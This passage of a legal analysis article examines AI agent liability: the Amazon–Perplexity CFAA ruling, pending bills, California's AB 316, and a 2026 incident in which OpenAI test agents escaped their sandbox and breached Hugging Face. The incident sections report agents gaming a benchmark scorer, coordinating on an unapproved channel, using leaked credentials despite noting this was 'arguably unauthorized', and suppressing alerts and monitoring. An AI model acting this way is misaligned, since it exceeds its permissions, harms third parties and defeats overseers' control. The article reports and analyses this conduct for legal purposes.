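The route the traffic took also explains why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. Power's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that the *Power Ventures* court assumed in 2016, with little analysis, that there was access. The panel also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant is more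 active than that extension, but neither developer's servers contacted the website directly. *Power Ventures* is still good law, and a company whose own computers keep logging in after a cease-and-desist letter remains at risk.

The judges supported their reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Amazon's lawsuit was civil, but the same words in the CFAA also define a crime, so they have to mean the same thing in both kinds of case. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA, the customers who sent the Assistant had arguably helped it do so. The court thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a browser to shop from their own accounts.

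The wording of California's statute was slightly more favorable to Amazon. It defines access more broadly and also applies to anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, which fairly describes sending instructions to the Assistant. The panel still held that the customer was the relevant person under that law too.

### What the ruling left open

Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, Amazon could still win on fuller evidence. Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). He limited the holding to the Assistant's interactions with Amazon.com and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Contract claims also remain available. The decision binds federal trial courts in the western states, but appeals courts elsewhere can disagree.

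Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted". The appeal depended on which computers communicated with which, so proof that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the ruling's factual basis.

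### How a different AI agent might fare

Many AI agents work differently from Comet, so the table applies the Ninth Circuit's cases to four designs. Only the first design is close to one in a decided case about an AI agent, and the results for the other three are predictions.

| How the AI agent works | Whose computer contacts the site | The developer's likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
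| In a browser on the user's machine, on request | The user's | Probably no access |
| On the developer's servers, reading public pages | The developer's | Access, but probably not unauthorized |
| On the developer's servers, logged in to an account after the site objected | The developer's | Serious risk under *Power Ventures* |
| On the user's machine, choosing its own sites and tasks | The user's | Unsettled |

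When one of OpenAI's Dots opens a store's website, the request presumably comes from the Dot's cloud computer, so OpenAI could not use the argument that worked for Perplexity. If the store had already told OpenAI to stay off its site, *Power Ventures* would be the closest precedent.

OpenAI could still argue that a Dot's cloud computer is a machine the user operates from a distance. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* copyright case, about a video recorder that a cable company ran for its customers. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A judge could treat a Dot's cloud computer the same way, but that argument is easier to make about a specific request than about a Dot that has been working alone for three weeks.

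The answer also depends on which pages the AI agent opens. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization." A cloud-based AI agent that only compares public prices therefore carries much less legal risk than one that logs in.

It is harder to assess AI agents that act more independently. The panel noted that the Assistant cannot work entirely on its own and needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. If a user once told an AI agent to keep the house stocked, and months later it opened an account at a store the user had never heard of, it would be hard to argue that the user accessed that store's computers. Software cannot be "whoever", so a court would have to decide that the developer accessed them or that nobody did in the legal sense. Cooley expects that a developer with greater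 control over its AI agent would be more likely to count as the one who accessed the site. An agent that depends less on its user therefore creates the most legal risk for a developer whose own servers make the decisions instead.

### The store's interests and the shopper's

Amazon has a serious security argument. Customers' accounts hold addresses, order histories and stored cards, which are all at risk if someone hijacks an AI agent through prompt injection. Amazon would then have to deal with the disputed orders, although it had no say in which software the customer used. It can't easily manage that risk if the software looks like an ordinary browser. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that used "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

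Amazon also wants to decide who does business in its store. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) summarizes its reasons as security, privacy and transparency. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

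Amazon's evidence in the Perplexity case was weaker than its argument. The Ninth Circuit found little proof of the cybersecurity harm, and it reasoned that shoppers who got a bad deal would blame the Assistant they had chosen. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out. Perplexity says the lawsuit protects Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon has tested its own feature, "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites (PPC Land, *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*).

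Perplexity argues that customers have the right to visit their own accounts and choose their browser, so they should not need the store's consent to use better software for the same task. In its opening brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users had installed.

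Civil liberties groups took Perplexity's side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and three other organizations argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. The court credited EFF with the clearest account of the system. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. After the ruling, EFF wrote that big companies too often use the CFAA to bully upstarts, and that the risk worries even programmers who only build tools for other people.

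Applying hacking law to this dispute could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution, which is a good reason not to use it. Stores could still refuse AI agents under contract law, since breach of contract doesn't carry a prison sentence. Customers could use an AI agent without concealing it, but stores can easily block agents that identify themselves.

### Are customers now liable?

If the customer is the one who enters Amazon's computers, Amazon might sue the customer, a possibility Goldman raises in his comments. Hacking liability seems unlikely while the account is open, because the customer has a valid password and visits only the parts of the site that the account covers. *Van Buren* held that a person does not exceed authorized access by entering permitted areas for an improper purpose, and a ban on AI agents looks like a similar limit on how customers use access they already have. A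 customer who sends an AI agent back after Amazon has closed the account would have a weaker defense.

Websites have a stronger case under contract law. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its users' terms of service. People who sent Muse to Amazon in September saw a popup stating that an unauthorized AI agent's continued access violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. A customer who continues after such a notice has probably broken the contract, if the terms are enforceable. But Amazon would struggle to show much loss from the sale of a pack of batteries, so the realistic penalty is a blocked session or a closed account.

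Developers have more to lose. After LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ with the CFAA, the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended in a consent judgment against hiQ, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray notes.

That approach works only against a developer that has accepted the site's terms, for example by opening an account to test its product. Against other developers, a site could allege tortious interference, which means that the developer knowingly induced customers to break their contracts with the site. It could also claim trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with movable property such as servers. In California that claim generally requires actual harm to the computers or their operation, and an AI agent that shops at roughly human speed may cause none.

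Wilson Sonsini also mentions the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the circumvention of some technical protections. Amazon might bring such a claim over Perplexity's quick update after Amazon's August barrier, but it would need to show that the barrier protected copyrighted material. There is some precedent for suing a toolmaker on other grounds. Goldman cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce concert tickets. The facts are unclear, but Goldman reads them as showing that the brokers operated the software themselves, with continuing help from RMG.

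### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in July 2026. The bill would give people a right to delegate tasks to an AI agent and establish a principle of equal access, under which a business could not turn customers away merely because they had sent software. That principle would restrict refusals like Amazon's popup.

The bill would also impose duties on the companies behind AI agents, similar to those of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. A shopping agent that recommended a television because the manufacturer had paid the agent's developer would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The companies behind AI agents would also have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency.

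Registration would meet part of Amazon's objection, because a store would have a better chance of finding out who was responsible for an AI agent. It would not resolve the security argument, because a registered agent can still be manipulated by a malicious page. A store that blocks an agent for safety may also be protecting its advertising revenue, so courts or the Commission would have to decide which blocks were legitimate.

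The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Warner would then have to introduce it again. For now, a website can block a customer's AI agent, and the customer has no general federal right to insist on sending one.

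## Who is guilty of hacking when no one told the AI agent to break in?

Comet's users had asked it to visit Amazon. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, though nobody had asked them to go there. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly did something similar would have committed a crime under the CFAA. But CFAA offenses depend on what the defendant intended or knew.

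### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do.

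Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents for the test. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR and another research group, Redwood Research, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

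The AI agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, on July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and later counted about 17,600 actions in the whole campaign, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the private data as limited and says the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

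Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence that its own AI agents were responsible on July 20, and it said so publicly on July 21.

Other companies soon reported similar events. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). By September it had disclosed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were running in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta also disclosed an intrusion.

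In an earlier case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### What the hacking law requires a person to intend

The CFAA, at 18 U.S.C. § 1030, contains several offenses. Four of them could fit a break-in like this one:

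| Provision | What the defendant did | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information | Intended the unauthorized access |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sent a program, code or command that caused damage | Knew about the sending and intended the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessed a computer without authorization and caused damage | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
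| (a)(5)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorization and caused damage and loss | Intended the access; nothing further for the damage |

A person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who doesn't notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed is only negligent, and negligence alone does not satisfy any of these provisions.

Recklessness appears only once in the table, where it applies to causing damage. Three of the four offenses require intentional access, so a person who recklessly lets an unauthorized access happen has not committed them, however bad the result. The other offense does not mention access, but it requires intent to cause damage.

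Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove, before bringing charges, that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not use the current CFAA to bring a charge over these incidents.

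### The engineer, the company and the AI agent

An engineer who started the July test knowingly sent commands to OpenAI's machines. She wanted the AI agents to attack practice systems inside the sandbox, and OpenAI had the right to attack those systems. She did not intend to enter or damage Hugging Face's computers, so none of the four provisions fits.

Some of OpenAI's staff had more warning. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to AI agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. That decision looks bad in hindsight, but the staff failed to prevent something they had not intended. Criminal law usually punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to act, and the CFAA does not create a duty to supervise software.

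Prosecutors could charge the company instead. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This form of vicarious liability normally requires a guilty employee, and an AI agent doesn't count as one because the law treats it as a tool.

Some courts have let juries treat a company's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). That theory would help prosecutors against OpenAI. One of its teams saw an AI agent using the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand its significance. Under the theory, the company arguably knew that its AI agents were escaping their sandboxes. But other courts have been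 skeptical of the theory, and combined knowledge would not establish an intention to enter Hugging Face.

The clearest signs of a guilty mind are in the AI agents' own records. While using a leaked credential, one agent wrote that its conduct was "arguably unauthorized" and that the external service was unrelated to its task, but that the goal still mattered. Similar messages from a human suspect would help a prosecutor prove intent, but under the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling, software cannot be the offender.

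OpenAI would find it harder than Perplexity did to deny that it accessed the computers, because the AI agents ran on OpenAI's infrastructure and no customer had sent them. But OpenAI has a much better argument about intent.

### The student who released a worm

People have lost control of software before. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program called a worm onto the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the worm to use little of each computer's capacity. To limit duplicates, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would set their computers to falsely report having one, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven.

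Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, rejected that argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It held that "intentionally" in the statute at the time applied to the unauthorized access, not to the resulting harm. Congress has since rewritten that provision into the three damage offenses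 in the table.

*Morris* helps prosecutors when a person sends software into other people's computers and it does more damage than expected. Morris wrote the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, and his mistake was about what would happen as a result. OpenAI built a sandbox, though a flawed one, to keep its AI agents out of other people's computers, so it was mistaken about whether they would get in at all.

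A small change in the facts would make an AI agent case much more like *Morris*. Suppose a business tells an AI agent to get a competitor's price list by any means, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server and crashes it. The business could not defend itself by saying it expected the agent to break in without crashing the server. If it had asked only for "competitor prices", the prosecutor would again have to prove that someone intended the intrusion.

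### Was it reckless, and would the next time be?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used the word "reckless" in a letter to OpenAI about the test and the company's reported failure to act on what it found (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Whether anyone was reckless in the legal sense depends on what particular people realized before July 11.

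The evidence against OpenAI is substantial. Besides the warnings in May and June, the AI agents caused an outage of an internal service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The company's own investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

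In OpenAI's favor, its security team blocked the routes it knew about and removed exposed credentials before the tests resumed. The known warnings mostly concerned its own network, and OpenAI says only that with hindsight "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. This record is good evidence of negligence. It may also show recklessness about an escape from the sandbox, but there is less evidence that anyone consciously accepted the risk of an attack on another company. Even if someone did, recklessness would not be enough, because the CFAA requires intentional access.

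Prosecutors sometimes prove knowledge through willful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision in a patent case, defendants are willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid confirming it. Staff who look at an alert and misjudge it have not deliberately avoided learning the truth. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against a manager who switches off monitoring because the reports might be embarrassing.

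Each incident strengthens the case that a company had the knowledge needed for a crime. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could credibly say it had not known its product could do this. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has reported that AI agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company that repeated the same test with the same weak sandbox would have trouble claiming it did not expect the result.

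Still, knowing that a model can hack is different from knowing that it will. This distinction is harder to apply when a company runs many AI agents. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into an outside system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. The company could truthfully say that any given agent probably won't break in, while being nearly certain that at least one will.

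Criminal law often treats people as intending a result that they know is practically certain. But courts hesitate to do so when the certainty is only statistical. A builder of many skyscrapers may be nearly sure that some worker will die, yet nobody calls the death intentional. The Restatement (Third) of Torts suggests limiting this rule to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim or a small group. If a criminal court agreed, a company that was nearly sure its AI agents would break into some outside system, but had no idea which one, could avoid conviction. That defense would be weaker if the agents had already attacked the same platform once.

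### Can the victim sue instead?

Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA, as Amazon did. A civil plaintiff only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, but it must still prove a violation, including the required intent.

Hugging Face would face another obstacle in Section 1030(g), which bars suits under the CFAA "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Hugging Face's most natural complaint is that OpenAI built a poor sandbox and failed to watch it, which sounds a lot like negligent design. Hugging Face could reply that it objects to the way OpenAI ran the test. That argument would avoid the bar, but Hugging Face would still have to show intentional access. The bar does not affect negligence claims under state law.

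The first reported lawsuit over the breach came from a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its AI agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and does not ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

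LASST relies on California's hacking law, under which the defendant must have acted "knowingly and without permission" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law's language on causing access, which did not help Amazon, fits these facts better because OpenAI started the AI agents. Knowledge is harder to prove, since OpenAI says it did not connect the agents to the breach until July 20. LASST must also show that it can sue, because the statute gives the civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data.

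California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community. Neither theory requires him to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. He asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but saying that the labs have identified the challenge will not help OpenAI argue that a future incident was unforeseeable.

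### Paul Ohm on the missing intent

On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession.

An employee who wrote that an intrusion was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on could face charges, and so could the employer. If software did the same thing, both cases may fail, even though the harm to Hugging Face is the same. Ohm told the senators that hacking laws could fall short because they require proof of intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote with humans in mind (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)).

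OpenAI's lawyers would object that changing those two words adds what the prosecution lacks, an employee who made a choice that society can blame and deter. They would say that if nobody at the company made that choice, a criminal conviction punishes an accident. Ohm's answer is partly to rely less on criminal law. He pointed to state negligence and product liability claims and to laws against unfair or deceptive practices, and praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations.

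He also asked Congress to impose strict liability when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, and to amend the CFAA so people could sue developers and deployers over an AI agent's cyberattack (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The CFAA already allows private suits, so the amendment would change little unless Congress also relaxed the intent requirement or the ban on negligent-design claims.

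Strict liability would make it unnecessary to argue about what OpenAI's staff knew, and it would give developers a reason to prevent accidents that they can foresee better than their victims can. But the version Ohm described would probably not have helped Hugging Face, which had data stolen and had to pay for the cleanup. A broader version would make developers pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Several Republican senators at the hearing worried more generally that restrictions would help China overtake American companies.

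### Attributing intent through software

The law professor Daniel Gervais and the AI researcher John Nay propose that the law attribute intent through an AI system to the people or company behind it, without making the system a legal person. *Operational Agency* (2026) has a similar aim and finds precedents in older legal fictions. Roman law did not treat slaves as legal persons but held their masters liable for the slaves' commercial dealings, to the extent the masters had authorized them. Modern courts sometimes treat a senior officer's intent as the corporation's.

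Under this approach, a court considering July's events could start with the AI agents' own records, which show a plan to enter Hugging Face and an awareness that permission was doubtful. The court would then ask who chose the goal, removed safeguards and kept the system running, and could treat the plan as OpenAI's. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argue that the law should ascribe intentions to AI programs, and should treat the programs as intending the foreseeable outcomes of what they do.

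Desai and Riedl criticize treating software as a legal agent just because it looks and acts like one. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), also thinks agency law presumes that the system itself bears some underlying responsibility, which makes that law least useful when AI is fast, autonomous and opaque. Gervais and Nay avoid part of this problem by refusing to make the software a person, but they still need a reason to treat its output as somebody's intent.

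The Hugging Face records show how difficult that could be. One AI agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A court would have to decide which of several hundred AI agents expressed OpenAI's intent. The text a model produces while it works may also not accurately reflect why it acted. The Roman comparison could help OpenAI, which had authorized attacks only on practice targets.

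Borrowed intent is more likely to succeed as a theory in civil cases, where a court mainly decides who should pay. Federal judges cannot create crimes, and the rule of lenity discourages them from reading an unclear statute broadly. Congress will have to authorize the theory explicitly before anyone can be imprisoned on that basis under the CFAA.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want Congress to amend the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would impose criminal and civil liability on developers and deployers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's main provisions.

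A deployer would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. This wording requires the deployer to have knowledge but seems to apply recklessness to the software, which would be an odd question for a jury. Hawley described the plan more simply, as liability for reckless deployment. The difference matters to a business that has read about the July incidents and strongly suspects that its AI agent might stray, because the business could be reckless without knowing what the agent would do.

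A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its AI agent was capable of hacking and failed to use reasonable safeguards against it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so this duty goes well beyond current law. Knowledge of the capability would be easy to prove against any leading AI company, since these companies test their models' hacking skills and publish the results. Most cases would therefore be about whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

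Such a rule would completely change OpenAI's position, because it would matter little whether anyone wanted to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might have some. The trial would focus on the sandbox, the June alert that no one acted on and the decision to restart the tests in July.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt. State officials do not normally prosecute federal crimes, so giving them this power would be a striking change if it covers criminal charges as well as civil suits. Victims could presumably use the CFAA's existing right to sue. But a claim about missing safeguards resembles a claim about negligent design, which section 1030(g) bars, so Congress would also have to change that bar to avoid a conflict.

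Murphy has said that executives could face prison. That is a severe penalty for failing to notice a risk, and engineers would have little guidance on what counts as "reasonable safeguards" when nobody yet knows how to contain these systems reliably. Bailey is unsure that an amendment aimed at AI agents would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. A supporter of the amendment could answer that the CFAA's intent requirement already favors AI agents, because a company that uses them can cause a break-in without any person intending it.

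The senators announced the bill on October 1, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it, while LaCasse described only plans to do so. It has not become law, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI AGENT Act. Even if it passes, prosecutors could not charge OpenAI with its new crimes over the July breach, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

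## Can a company escape liability because its AI agent acted on its own?

A company that never intended a break-in may avoid a hacking conviction but still owe damages, because most lawsuits over accidents do not depend on intent. California no longer accepts the defense that the AI agent, rather than the company that deployed it, made the decision. The company can still defeat a negligence claim by arguing that everyone there had been careful, even when the victim has lost a lot of money.

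### What AB 316 took away

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The word "used" covers deployers, such as a landlord whose AI agent handles repair requests. Read literally, it also covers a private person who sends an AI agent shopping.

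By 2025, few defendants had tried to escape liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own. California's Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis *AB 316* (2025), knew of no one who had succeeded and used a Canadian case as its example. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

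Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the California bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Its power is doubtful, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought in *AB 316* (2025) that the defense would probably have failed in California anyway.

The bill's opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature responded with an amendment on September 2, 2025, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes as a clarification. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which is the share of the blame that belongs to someone else. In practice, the line falls roughly here:

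| What the deployer argues | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The AI agent chose to do this, so we are not responsible | No |
| A power failure had already destroyed the data | Yes, this disputes causation |
| No careful company would have expected this kind of failure | Yes, this concerns foreseeability |
| The customer gave the AI agent the wrong instructions | Yes, this concerns comparative fault |
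| We tested and supervised the AI agent properly | Yes, this denies carelessness, which the plaintiff must prove |

The first and third arguments can sound similar. A lawyer barred from arguing that "the AI agent decided to do it" can still argue that "nobody could have foreseen that it would". The September amendment expressly allows evidence on foreseeability, and courts follow the final text, although an early committee analysis suggested that the bill was meant to block claims that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. A sensible reading would let a deployer show what a careful company would have known about the risk, but would not excuse the deployer just because software made the choice.

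AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. TechNet said the bill risked imposing strict liability, and the Assembly committee replied that it left the basis for liability unchanged. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that it would not make cases any easier for plaintiffs to prove.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects other states to follow California. Utah already had a narrower rule from 2024 that stops businesses accused of violating certain consumer protection laws from blaming generative AI. A deployer in a state without such a statute would still struggle to blame its AI agent, because people usually cannot escape liability by blaming their tools.

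### The deleted records

Suppose a hosting company stores order records for a chain of furniture stores. The host gives a maintenance AI agent broad permissions and tells it to free up storage space every night. One night, the agent misclassifies the chain's records as duplicates and deletes them. The backup system copies the deletion before anyone notices, and the chain spends $200,000 reconstructing its orders. The host had tested the agent for three months and set it up the way its competitors set up theirs.

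To win a negligence claim, the chain must prove that the host owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage.

**Duty.** California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The duty is much narrower when the victim has lost money without any injury to a person or property. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit report. The lender could not recover from the accountants in negligence because it had no special relationship with them.

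The host would argue that the chain's loss was also purely economic and that their contract should govern it. The chain would answer that the records were its property. It could cite *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), in which New York's highest court let a man sue over the taking of his electronic records as if they had been paper. If that argument fails, the chain may have to rely on the contract, which may cap what it can recover.

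**Breach.** Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

Suppose the AI agent has a 1 in 50 chance each year of wrongly deleting a customer's records, which would cost $200,000. The expected loss is then $4,000 a year. If the only way to prevent the loss is to have a person approve every deletion, at $60,000 a year, the host is not negligent for not doing so. If a 24-hour delay before deletions became final would have prevented the loss for only $1,000 a year, the host should have had one. The chain's lawyers will therefore look for the cheapest precaution the host left out. Both sides will argue about the probability, P, because nobody has much data on how often a new AI agent makes this mistake.

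The host's compliance with industry practice helps its defense but does not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The chain would make the same argument about the AI agent's broad permissions, citing advice from CISA and its partners to give AI agents only the access they need.

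The chain may not need to know exactly what went wrong inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court may reasonably infer fault when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)). The chain could similarly argue that live records do not normally disappear unless someone was careless. But that inference is weaker if AI agents occasionally delete live records even at well-run companies, and the host can respond with its test results.

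**Causation and damage.** The deletion clearly caused the loss, and under AB 316 the host could not argue that the AI agent's own decision broke the causal link. The chain must still show that the missing precaution would have saved the records. The damage is easy to prove, but the chain may not recover all of it. If the host had advised customers to keep their own copies, and a jury assigned the chain 25 percent of the blame for not doing so, the award would fall to $150,000.

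If the jury finds that the host took every precaution worth its cost, there is no breach, and the chain recovers nothing in negligence, even though the host's AI agent destroyed the chain's records and the chain did nothing wrong. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

### If a technician had deleted them

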